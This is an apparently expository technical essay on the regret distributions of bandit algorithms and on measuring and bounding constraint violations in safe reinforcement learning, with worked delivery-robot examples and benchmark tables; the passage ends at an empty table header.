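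An artificial example shows how little can be learned about such a tail from the mean. Suppose regret never exceeds a million, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x for every x from 1 up to that maximum. Expected regret is then about 15, but the standard deviation is about 1,400. If the maximum rises to 100 million, the mean rises only to about 19, while the standard deviation rises to about 14,000. Fan and Glynn show more generally that for any p above 1, the average of regret to the power p grows at least roughly as T^(p−1). Average squared regret therefore grows at least roughly as fast as T, even though average regret grows only as log T.

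The tail is thinner when no single result can be very bad. If the robot's reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, the exponent for these two routes is −(ln 0.2 / ln 0.5), or about −2.3. If the road's average is 0.55 instead of 0.8, the exponent is −1.15. Panda and Agrawal extend the upper bounds to much broader classes of rewards. They also show that the condition behind the exact 1/x tail fails for two common classes, one of which is the class of all bounded rewards. This limits the result only modestly, because every family that Fan and Glynn consider includes problems with exponents arbitrarily close to −1.

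### Wrong assumptions about noise

The last column of the robot's table covers the case where the designer built the index assuming a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 2. In that case, the chance of losing 300,000 after the first road trip rises from 1 in 70 million to 1 in 360.

For normal rewards, Fan and Glynn give the exponent of the regret distribution's tail as −σ²/σ₀², where σ² is the variance the algorithm assumes and σ₀² is the true variance. If the algorithm assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 2, the exponent is −1/4, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(3/4). At a million decisions, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while ln T is about 14. Underestimating the variance by more brings the growth arbitrarily close to linear.

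Even a slight underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow as a power of T, the number of decisions, instead of logarithmically. But if the true variance is 10 per cent above the assumed one, that power is about T^0.09, which is only 3.5 after a million decisions. The effect is alarming only if the error is large or the number of decisions is enormous.

Correlation between rewards has the same effect as extra variance. An algorithm may assume the right variance but treat successive rewards as independent when they are not. If the correlation between one reward and the next is 0.5, the tail is at least as heavy as x^(−1/3), and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3). A traffic jam that delays several trips in a row creates this kind of correlation, but it fits the theorem imperfectly. Fan and Glynn assume that an action's conditions change only when the learner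 uses it, whereas a real jam can clear while the robot takes other routes.

Designers can assume more noise than they expect, provided they know some upper limit. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) studies rewards dominated by rare extreme outcomes, as in financial investment. It proves that a learner with no information about how extreme the outcomes are cannot have a sublinear regret guarantee that holds uniformly over all the possibilities.

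### The price of a thinner tail

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Replacing 2 ln t in the robot's index with 2(1 + b) ln t changes the exponent of the tail from −1 to −(1 + b) and multiplies expected regret by 1 + b. With b = 1, the chance of losing more than 100,000 falls from the order of 1 in 100,000 to the order of 1 in 10 billion, and expected regret doubles. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this exponent across a class of problems with lower expected regret. For normal noise, the change is equivalent to assuming a variance 1 + b times as large, so it also protects against underestimating the variance by up to that factor.

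They checked the predictions in simulations with two actions whose average rewards were 0.1 and 0. Over 7,000 decisions, the measured exponents were close to −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75 as b rose from 0 to 0.75. The simulations also matched the predictions for wrong variances and for correlated rewards.

The tail is still a power of x, however. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that if a policy has logarithmic expected regret on every fixed problem, its worst-case chance of linear regret (regret proportional to T) falls no faster than some power of T. A much thinner tail therefore requires giving up logarithmic expected regret.

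Simchi-Levi and colleagues keep a guarantee for the worst case, which is the hardest problem for a given number of trials, T. The hardest problems have two actions that differ by only about 1/√T, too little for the learner to tell them apart reliably in T trials. As a result, no policy can have worst-case expected regret below the order of √T. Their policy achieves √(T ln T), and its chance of linear regret falls like exp(−c√T) for some constant c.

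They do it by changing the bonus for an action with n uses from

σ√(η ln T / n) to σ√(ηT ln T) / n,

where σ measures the noise and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The new bonus is √(T/n) times the old one. At a horizon of a million, that makes it 1,000 times as large after one use and 10 times as large after 10,000 uses.

The new bonus is divided by n, as the total reward is in an average, so it has the same effect as adding a credit of σ√(ηT ln T) points to each action's total reward at the start. With η = 4, the robot's credit for each route is about 7,400 points, so a first trip that scores −4.75 barely reduces it. Under the ordinary index, the equivalent credit after one trip is never more than about 5 points, so a single trip could use it up.

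The credit raises regret in ordinary runs because the park gets it too. At T = 1,000,000, ln T is 13.8, √T is 1,000 and √(T ln T) is about 3,700. The robot has to take the park about 24,000 times before the park's credit is small enough for the road to win consistently, so an ordinary run has a regret of about 7,200 instead of 92. But Simchi-Levi and colleagues' bound puts the chance of losing 300,000 below 1 in 10^53. If the standard deviation is really 2, the bound is still below 1 in 300 million.

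A designer who cares only about average reward and trusts the noise estimate should refuse this trade. A 1 in 70 million chance of losing 300,000 adds about 0.004 to expected regret, while removing that chance adds about 7,000. The trade makes sense if the designer doubts the noise estimate, or considers one ruined run much worse than many small shortfalls with the same total. It also adds less regret on hard problems, where ordinary UCB already has regret of order √(T ln T).

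In practice a smaller credit may be enough. Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated 500 decisions among four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Always choosing the best action would earn 400 on average. They varied κ = σ√η, which scales both bonuses, and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting.

| κ | Average total reward, standard UCB | Average total reward, UCB with new bonus |
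|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 339 | 371 |
| 0.2 | 349 | 361 |
| 0.4 | 360 | 339 |
| 0.8 | 369 | 310 |

The best settings of the two versions earn almost the same, but the totals varied widely between runs with the standard bonus and stayed close together with the new one. Many runs with the standard bonus ended near 200 or 300 after settling on the third- or second-best action, especially when κ was small. For the robot's million trips, κ = 0.1 would cut the loss from 7,200 to about 370, but the proven bound on the chance of disaster would then be above 1 and so guarantee nothing.

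Designers can also choose a policy in between. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible tail for a policy whose expected regret on a fixed problem grows as T^β. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance of a regret above x falls like exp(−T^β) if the horizon is known in advance, and like exp(−x^β) if it isn't. With β = 1/2, T = 1,000,000 and x = 10,000, these expressions equal exp(−1,000) and exp(−100). If a product keeps learning until its maker withdraws it, its horizon isn't known in advance, so it gets the weaker guarantee.

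The most recent method, in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026), uses no estimate of the noise. The learner must use any action with fewer than g(t) trials, where g grows slightly faster than log t. Otherwise it favours the action that has done best so far. If extreme rewards are sufficiently rare, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the shortfalls Δ, plus a constant. The chance of very large regret eventually falls faster than any power of x.

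"Eventually" can be a long time. For two actions with normal rewards, Gupta and colleagues find that the chance of linear regret is about exp(−Δ²g(T)/2σ²), and that no policy with the same limit on expected regret can improve on the exponent. If g(T) is (ln T)², the robot has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of a disastrous run over a million trips, far higher than with ordinary UCB and the right noise estimate. The chance given by the formula drops below 1/T only after about 4.5 billion trips.

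### From bandits to neural networks

Khodadadian and Moharrami extend the analysis from bandits to Markov decision processes small enough for the learner to keep a separate record for each combination of state and action. They replace the usual log K in the exploration bonus with K^α, where K is the number of episodes, and prove upper limits on the chance of every large value of regret. With α = 1/2 and a million episodes, K^α is 1,000 while log K is about 14, and the limit on expected regret again grows accordingly. Their theorems cover the modified algorithms and don't establish how heavy the tail of regret is for the ordinary ones. Khodadadian and Moharrami describe the tail behaviour of regret in reinforcement learning as still poorly understood.

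No such theorem exists for large neural networks. Fan and Glynn's result assumes a fixed list of actions, stable rewards and a learner with the lowest possible expected regret on every problem in a class. Nobody has shown that a neural network trained during use meets the last condition. Networks also generalise, so experience with one action changes how they treat others. This could lead a network to return to a good action after a bad start, or to rule out a good action it has never tried. The tail of its regret distribution could therefore be thinner or heavier than 1/x.

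The mechanism that produces these rare, very large losses requires much weaker conditions than the theorem does. It can arise whenever a system stops collecting data about options it has rejected. Cursor's Tab model, for example, gets no response to a suggestion it no longer shows.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, observed something similar in small language models. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with five actions, then tested them on new problems in 64 runs of 300 decisions each. The weights were fixed during the test, and the models learned from a summary of past results in the prompt. Rewarding a model with 7 billion parameters for making the same choices as UCB raised its average reward per decision from 0.79 to 1.05, slightly above UCB's 1.04. But in 9.4 per cent of runs the trained model never chose the best action after decision 150, compared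 with zero before training and 4.7 per cent for UCB.

The model's written reasoning suggests why. The model had settled on a formula like UCB's, but with a bonus that depends only on how often it has used an action, not on how much time has passed. Ordinary UCB gradually raises the index of a neglected action until the learner tries it again, whereas the model's formula leaves the index unchanged. A robot that followed this formula after a terrible first trip by road might therefore never take the road again.

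The evidence is thin, since 9.4 per cent of 64 runs is six runs and 4.7 per cent is three. A test of this size also can't reliably detect rarer failures. If a policy abandoned the best action in 1 run out of 100, about half of all 64-run tests would include no such run.

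## Adding up violations of a safety limit

A thin tail of regret protects a company against a run that earns far too little, but not the people nearby from harm, because regret measures only reward. Weak and strong violation measure harm instead. Their formulas look almost the same but allow very different behaviour.

### Weak and strong violation

Let R(π) be the expected reward of one episode under policy π, H(π) its expected harm, and d the harm limit. In symbols, a constrained Markov decision process poses the problem

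maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d.

The solution serves as the reference policy. If the learner uses policy π_k in episode k, then over K episodes

Weak violation = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of H(π_k) − d

Strong violation = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of max(0, H(π_k) − d).

Regret also has weak and strong versions. Weak regret is the ordinary kind. Strong regret gives no credit for episodes in which the learner got more reward than the reference policy, which it can do by breaking the limit.

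Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy square on every trip, with a harm limit of 1. Driving fast earns a reward of 12 with an expected harm of 2, and driving slowly earns 8 with no harm. The best policy within the limit is to flip a fair coin before each trip to choose the speed, which gives an expected reward of 10 and an expected harm of exactly 1. Suppose the learner instead drives fast on odd trips and slowly on even ones. After 1,000 trips, it has the following scores.

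| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 1,000 |
| Violation | 0 | 500 |

This robot gets perfect weak scores although it breaks the limit on every second trip, and driving very carefully on one trip does not undo a crash on the trip before. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) use this kind of alternation to argue that weak scores can't establish safety during learning.

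The strong score also has a gap. The coin-flipping robot drives fast on about half its trips, just as the alternating robot does, so pedestrians are no safer with it. But its strong violation is zero, because its expected harm before each flip is 1. The formula detects a learner that switches between policies, but not variation that a single policy produces by chance.

The gap is wider for rare disasters. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm 60 has an expected harm of 0.06, far below the limit. A learner that always used this policy would have no strong violation, even in a run where the disaster happened. Learner B had a strong violation of 59 in the earlier comparison only because the limit there applied to actual harm, rather than to expected harm as in most theorems about constrained decision processes.

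### How a Lagrangian method works

The most popular algorithms for these problems turn the limit into a penalty that changes during learning. They are called *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* methods, after the expression they use, the Lagrangian:

R(π) − λ(H(π) − d).

Here λ is the penalty per unit of harm. The algorithm adjusts the policy (the "primal" variable) and the penalty (the "dual" variable) in turn.

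1. It starts with some policy and a penalty of zero.
2. It runs an episode and updates its estimates of reward and harm.
3. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high reward after subtracting λ times their harm.
4. It adds η(H(π) − d) to λ, where η is the step size. The penalty therefore rises after a breach and falls after a cautious episode, though never below zero.
5. It repeats from step 2.

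In the simplest version, the robot always picks the speed with the higher score at the current penalty λ. Driving fast scores 12 − 2λ and driving slowly scores 8, leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both. With a step size of 0.8, the first six trips go like this.

| Trip | Penalty λ | Score of fast | Score of slow | Robot drives | Next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 8 | fast | 0.8 |
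| 2 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 8 | fast | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 8 | fast | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 8 | slow | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 8 | fast | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 8 | slow | 1.6 |

From trip 3 onward the robot alternates between the two speeds forever. Giving it the right penalty, λ = 2, would not help, because both speeds and every mixture of them would then score 8. The coin flip would score no better than driving fast every time.

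Primal-dual algorithms usually change the policy gradually, which makes the swings longer. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of driving fast and, after each trip, multiplies its odds of driving fast by exp(0.5 × (4 − 2λ)), where λ is the penalty. The penalty is also updated with a step size of 0.5. The robot's expected harm is above the limit on trips 2 to 12, below it on trips 13 to 28, and above it again from trip 29. The penalty keeps rising while the robot is over the limit, even after λ passes 2 and the odds of driving fast start to fall, so it is far too high by the time the robot has slowed down.

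The usual theorems show that such swings above and below the limit average out. If developers pick one of the past policies at random for each future episode, the expected harm of this mixture is close to the limit. This is useful to a developer who trains in a simulator and deploys the mixture. It does not protect people in a real square where a robot is learning, because the robot has already made the fast trips that exceeded the limit.

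Designers accept this because Lagrangian methods need little compute and work with neural networks. Müller and colleagues observe that most modern deep-learning algorithms for constrained decision processes follow the primal-dual scheme.

### Stopping the swings

Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta set out the problem in 2020 and proved that strong regret and strong violation can be kept from growing faster than √K. However, their algorithm solves a large linear program in every episode, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states and actions. For Lagrangian methods, they could bound only the weak scores, and they left open whether such methods could achieve sublinear strong scores.

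Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their penalty gets steeper as the violation grows. For the robot, this makes the coin flip the single best choice once λ reaches 2, so the robot has no reason to jump between extremes. They proved bounds of order √K. Their method requires solving a harder optimisation problem in each episode, and the designer must supply a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on how far that policy stays within the safety limit. The learner uses this policy for a fixed number of episodes before it tries anything else. Their example of such a policy is driving a racing car very slowly so that it stays on the track.

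The 2024 paper needs only the assumption that a strictly safe policy exists. It damps the swings in two ways. The policy earns a small bonus for randomness, and the penalty leaks a little after every episode:

new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(H(π) − d),

where τ sets the amount of damping. The leak introduces an error of its own. Once the penalty has settled, the old and new λ are equal, which requires H(π) − d = τλ. The algorithm therefore comes to rest slightly above the limit. With τ = 0.1 and a small enough step size, the robot would settle at an expected harm of about 1.2. Less damping means a smaller error but longer swings, and the theorem has to trade one against the other. With τ = K^(−1/7), Müller and colleagues proved that strong regret and strong violation grow no faster than about K^0.93.

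That was the first sublinear strong bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, but it is very weak. Leaving out constants, K^0.93 is about 380,000 at a million episodes, or 0.38 per episode, while √K is 1,000. Bringing the average excess down to 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes under a √K bound and about 10^28 under this one.

Their simulation was more encouraging. They generated a random decision process with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward conflict with safety, because otherwise a learner can easily satisfy the limit and no swings appear. They tried six settings of each algorithm and reported the best. The undamped algorithm kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. A larger step size made it swing faster, but no step size made the swings smaller. With damping, the swings died down. The undamped algorithm did better on the weak scores, so a team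 choosing by those scores would have shipped the algorithm that never stopped violating the limit. These results come from settings tuned by hand. With the settings in the theorem, the benefit takes many more episodes to appear.

In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues then reached order √K with an efficient primal-dual algorithm. After each episode, the algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of the policy's harm, as low as the data plausibly allow. It sets the penalty to its maximum if this estimate is above the limit and to zero otherwise, rather than changing it gradually.

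The maximum penalty is (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is how far the safest policy stays below the limit. This is large enough that no policy can gain by being unsafe. For the robot, any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty of 4, driving fast scores 12 − 4 × (2 − 1) = 8, driving slowly also scores 8 because it incurs no penalty, and the coin flip scores 10. A cautious episode no longer earns credit that could offset a breach. The policy still changes gradually, so the robot does not jump between extremes.

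The designer has to know ρ, and the theorem covers only problems small enough to keep a separate record of every state and action. Its constants are also large. For one safety limit, 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 4 actions, the main term of the bound on strong violation is 10³ × 100 × √(4K), or 200 million at a million episodes. Even the worst possible learner could accumulate only 10 million in that time. The bound falls below the worst possible total only after about 400 million episodes. Stradi and colleagues established the rate at which violation grows, which is valuable for comparing algorithms, but nobody could use it to certify a product.

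Even an ideal bound of exactly √K doesn't determine how large individual violations are or when they happen. At a million episodes it permits a total excess of 1,000, which could be 10,000 episodes that exceed the limit by 0.1 or 100 episodes that exceed it by 10. All of them could come at the start. Some violation is unavoidable for a learner with no prior knowledge, because it can't tell that an action is harmful before trying it. Guaranteeing no violations requires further assumptions.

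*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) aims below the limit, by a margin that shrinks as learning proceeds, to try to ensure that strong violation hardly grows. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) focuses on the final policy, because most guarantees for primal-dual methods still concern averages.

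Weak scores are still in use. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds a "soft" violation, which adds up all the episodes and then replaces a negative total with zero. The formula contains the same "positive part" symbol as strong violation, but outside the sum, so a safe episode can still cancel an unsafe one.

### Limits that change from round to round

Theorists have found similar results in a simpler setting, *online convex optimisation*. In each round t, the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set (a region without dents or holes). The learner then sees a loss function and a constraint function g_t, and violates the constraint if g_t(x_t) is above zero. Both functions may change arbitrarily between rounds. Strong violation is the sum of max(0, g_t(x_t)) over T rounds.

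This setting is a better model of an advertising budget or a power limit in a wireless network than of driving, because a choice in one round has no effect on the next. The learner also sees the whole constraint function afterwards, whereas a driver who narrowly misses a cyclist doesn't find out what would have happened at other speeds.

The choice of reference action matters more than usual here. In 2009 Mannor and others proved that no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best fixed action that need only satisfy the constraints in total. Later researchers therefore required the reference action to satisfy the constraints in every round. Such an action may earn much less, so low regret against it is a smaller achievement.

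Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) show this trade-off in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. When the constraints are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, they use a more demanding reference, which satisfies the constraint only on average, and bound the signed sum, in which safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. When an adversary chooses the constraints, they use the less demanding reference and bound strong violation. In both cases they get regret of order √T and violation of order √T up to logarithmic factors, without assuming that a strictly safe action exists.

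With regret held at √T, the best known bound on strong violation for arbitrary constraints fell from T^(3/4) in 2022 to √T log T in 2024. The 2024 algorithm required T in advance, but a deployed system often has no planned end. The algorithm's bound at every earlier time t was also the same as its bound at T. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) gives a bound that holds at every t and is of order √t, ignoring logarithms. With the logarithms included, the bound falls below the largest violation possible in the paper's setting only after about 4 million rounds.

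*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that, in two dimensions, violation can be held to order T^(1/3) while regret stays at √T. Many theorists had believed that violation could not grow more slowly than √T at that level of regret, except when the learner adjusts only a single number. The algorithm analysed in the paper takes a step that reduces the latest loss, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. It incurs a violation only when a new constraint rules out its current point.

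The proof uses the area and perimeter that each cut removes from the remaining region. If the learner has to move a distance p and the cut has width w, the cut removes an area of at least pw/2. If w is large compared with p, the cut also shortens the perimeter by roughly p²/w or more, so the product of the two losses is at least of order p³. The region's area and perimeter are limited, so if T equal moves share them, each move can use up at most 1/T of both. This makes p³ at most of order 1/T² and p at most of order T^(−2/3), so the total distance over T moves is at most of order T^(1/3).

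At a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) gives a sequence of constraints on which this algorithm's violation in d dimensions is at least of order T^((d−1)/2d). This is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and T^0.45 in ten. The two-dimensional result disproves a conjecture from Balasundaram and colleagues' previous paper that the violation there doesn't grow with T. For a system that adjusts thousands of numbers, the exponent is close to one half, so most of the gain over √T disappears. The lower bound applies only to this algorithm, and another one might do better.

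The violation can also fall below √T if the limit changes slowly. According to *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026), if the limit moves by at most δ per round, the violation is of order √(Tδ) + Tδ, because the penalty can follow the limit without large swings. For a million rounds and δ = 0.0001, this expression equals 110. The same paper's baseline for arbitrary changes, T^(3/4), is about 32,000.

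### Cost rate and Safety Gym

None of these proofs covers the large neural networks that companies train, so the only way to know how much harm one does while learning is to measure it. Safety Gym (2019) was an early attempt to standardise this measurement. Its 18 environments with safety requirements combine three robots (a simple one called Point, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. Each step with an unsafe contact or position adds 1 to the violation total. An episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit in the published experiments was 25.

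Ray and colleagues score training by the *cost rate*, the total cost divided by the number of steps. They preferred it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, and to violation scores because those ignore all harm below the limit. A learner with a cost of 24 in every episode would have a strong violation of zero but would still do 24 unsafe things per episode. In their view, equal amounts of cost usually mean equal danger, whether above or below the limit.

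The table shows their results, averaged over the 18 environments with three runs in each. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore cost, and their Lagrangian versions add an adaptive penalty. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. All figures are relative to PPO. Return is the average episode reward at the end of training, and final excess is how far the finished policy's cost exceeds the limit.

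| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate in training | Final excess over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

Ray and colleagues ranked any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, so the Lagrangian methods came first and CPO did badly, a surprise they attributed to approximation errors in CPO. But PPO-Lagrangian earned about a quarter of PPO's return at about a quarter of its cost rate, so it did roughly as much harm per unit of reward as PPO, which has no safety method. CPO did about 18 per cent less. The comparison is rough because the return comes from the end of training and the cost rate from the whole of it. In the environments with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 and its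 cost rate 0.218, so the robot achieved nothing and still did harm. A learner can lower its cost rate by doing less, so the cost rate is hard to interpret without the return.

The measure also has the same weakness as weak violation. Ray and colleagues point out that the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate times the episode length is at most 25, which makes the critical cost rate 0.025. A run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has exactly this rate, so it passes. They concede that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one, despite being clearly less desirable, and that a much longer run can average away harm from early in training.

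Like every score here, the cost rate counts only what the designers specified. In the easier goal-reaching environments, for example, the robot can knock over a vase without raising the cost rate.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected cost of an episode treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They also find the cost rate too coarse. They instead measure how long the learner stays in danger, by dividing the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They keep the highest value from each batch of episodes, then average over the worst tenth of batches, separately for the beginning, middle and end of training.

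They designed a small game, Circle2D, to test this. The learner earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but every step inside the circle adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and a risk-averse algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. The table gives their consecutive-step scores along with those of TRPO-Lagrangian.

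| | First third | Middle third | Last third | Cost rate | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |

In the last third of training, WCSAC's worst episodes included unsafe stretches of about 25 steps, and CPO's included stretches of about 10. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. The difference in batch size strengthens this conclusion. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value, so the comparison was biased against CPO. But the experiment had only three runs per algorithm, and CPO's finished policy broke the limit, while WCSAC's almost never entered the circle.

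TRPO-Lagrangian has the best consecutive-step scores in the table but twice the cost rate of the others. It had learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone in every episode, which takes only nine steps. A learner that briefly breaks the limit in every episode can therefore look safer on this measure than one that rarely breaks it but occasionally gets stuck inside the zone. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading the score together with the cost per episode.

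Duration is also a poor substitute for severity. A robot that spends 25 steps in a zone with a speed limit scores 0.5, while one that kills someone in a collision lasting one step scores 0.02. Eckel and colleagues raise a good objection about rare severe events, but their score resolves it only for harms that get worse the longer they last.

Dividing cost by episode length corrects one distortion in cost per episode. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, a fall ends the episode, so a learner that falls early has less time to accumulate cost and its cost per episode looks low. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a rival algorithm in early training for this reason. When Eckel and colleagues divided by episode length, they found that TRPO-Lagrangian's unsafe stretches were relatively longer, at 0.85 against the rival's 0.76.

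### What researchers measured in 2026

Researchers still have no standard way to count violations. Some recent papers count those that occur during training, while others count only those by the finished policy. Small differences in definition can also hide many violations.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the fullest account of training. It reports the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit, the average excess in those episodes, and the average cost of all episodes. Multiplying the share by the average excess gives strong violation per episode, so reporting them separately loses nothing. Learner A from the earlier comparison would have a share of 10 per cent and an average excess of 1, and learner B a share of 0.1 per cent and an average excess of 59. A reader can see from these two numbers, but not from the total alone,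 that B's total comes from a disaster.

The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) mainly scores the result of training, but an appendix also gives the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the permitted cost. P3O, which adds a penalty for cost to PPO, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it also had the largest overshoot on all tasks except one. When it trained a simulated humanoid to run, its overshoot averaged more than 100% of the permitted cost. Choosing P3O for its learning speed alone might still be right when training in a simulator.

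*CSPO* (2026) measures how often training breaks the limit and how quickly it recovers. Its count leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when an untrained system is likely to do much of its harm. If all the harm done by learners A and B fell in the first 200 of their 1,000 episodes, both would score zero. The count also uses the average cost of each epoch, a batch of episodes between updates. If B's one harmful episode fell in an epoch of 100, the average would be 0.6, and the epoch would count as safe. Averaging within an epoch therefore lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, which strong violation was meant to prevent.

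Other papers examine only finished policies. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports the share of test episodes with any violation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more thorough. It trains each method ten times, selects one saved version from each run, and tests it on 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint, and the paper also gives the largest violation in all 10,000 test episodes. This is a demanding test of a fixed policy, but for a system that keeps learning after release, it doesn't measure the harm done while learning that policy or the effects of the next update.

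## Forbidding violations in every episode

Even the best bounds on strong violation let a learner break the harm limit some of the time. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* states that its guarantees do not imply safety in each episode of learning. A stricter requirement allows no violations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses, from episode 1 to episode K, must have an expected harm no greater than the limit d. The learner must therefore be safe even in the first episode, before it has any data. Theorists compare the algorithms that meet this requirement by their regret.

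### Why the learner needs a safe policy to start from

Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two unfamiliar paths under a harm limit of 1. One path has an expected harm of 3 per trip and the other has none, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Taking the left path with probability p gives an expected harm of 3p if the left path is the dangerous one and 3(1 − p) if the right one is. These add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more. Any policy for the first trip therefore breaks the limit in at least one of the two cases. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the problem itself, not to a weakness of their algorithm.

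A safe policy exists in both of those worlds, but this doesn't help the robot. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that the existence of a safe policy doesn't make learning safe if the learner doesn't know the policy. Most papers therefore assume that the designers supply a *strictly safe policy*, with an expected harm of at most d − ξ, where the margin ξ is greater than zero. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits. The robot crossing a busy square could drive slowly, which has an expected harm of 0. The limit is 1, so ξ is 1.

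Even if the designers have a safe policy but don't know its exact expected harm, the learner can still avoid every violation by running that policy and estimating its harm conservatively. If they have no safe policy, some violation is unavoidable. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that the total violation can still stay below a constant however many episodes the system runs, provided the learner knows how far below the harm limit some policy stays.

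That result is weaker than it sounds. The total in the theorem is a weak violation, so cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones. The constant is also about 400 million with 10 steps per episode, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1, even without its logarithms and numerical factors. Harm can't exceed 10 per episode in this setting, so the bound adds no information until the system has run for more than 40 million episodes.

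### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

When the designers do supply a safe policy, the difficulty is improving on it. A learner that always ran the safe policy would never break the limit, but its regret would grow linearly. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm that works as follows in each episode.

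1. From the data so far, it estimates the reward and harm of each policy, with a range of plausible values around each estimate.
2. If it is still too unsure how much harm the safe policy does, it runs the safe policy. In the simplest version, "too unsure" means by more than ξ/2.
3. Otherwise, it rules out every policy whose harm might exceed the limit, judging each by the highest plausible harm.
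4. From the remaining policies, it runs the one with the highest plausible reward.

The optimism about reward in step 4, as in UCB, makes the learner try policies it has little data on. The pessimism about harm in step 3 keeps those trials within the limit. Step 2 is necessary because the ranges are so wide at the start that even the safe policy would fail the test in step 3. Once the estimate of the safe policy's harm is accurate to within ξ/2, that policy passes with a margin, and so do policies that differ from it slightly. Running these other policies gives the learner information about actions that the safe policy never takes.

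The robot in the square earns 12 with an expected harm of 2 when it drives fast, and 8 with no harm when it drives slowly. Suppose the robot can use two bounds: a trip's harm never exceeds 10, and after N trips at one speed, the true expected harm at that speed is at most the observed average plus 5/√N. The table shows a typical run in which the observed averages equal the true values.

| Slow trips so far | Fast trips so far | Highest plausible harm, slow | Highest plausible harm, fast | Chance of driving fast on next trip | True expected harm |
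|---|---|---|---|---|---|
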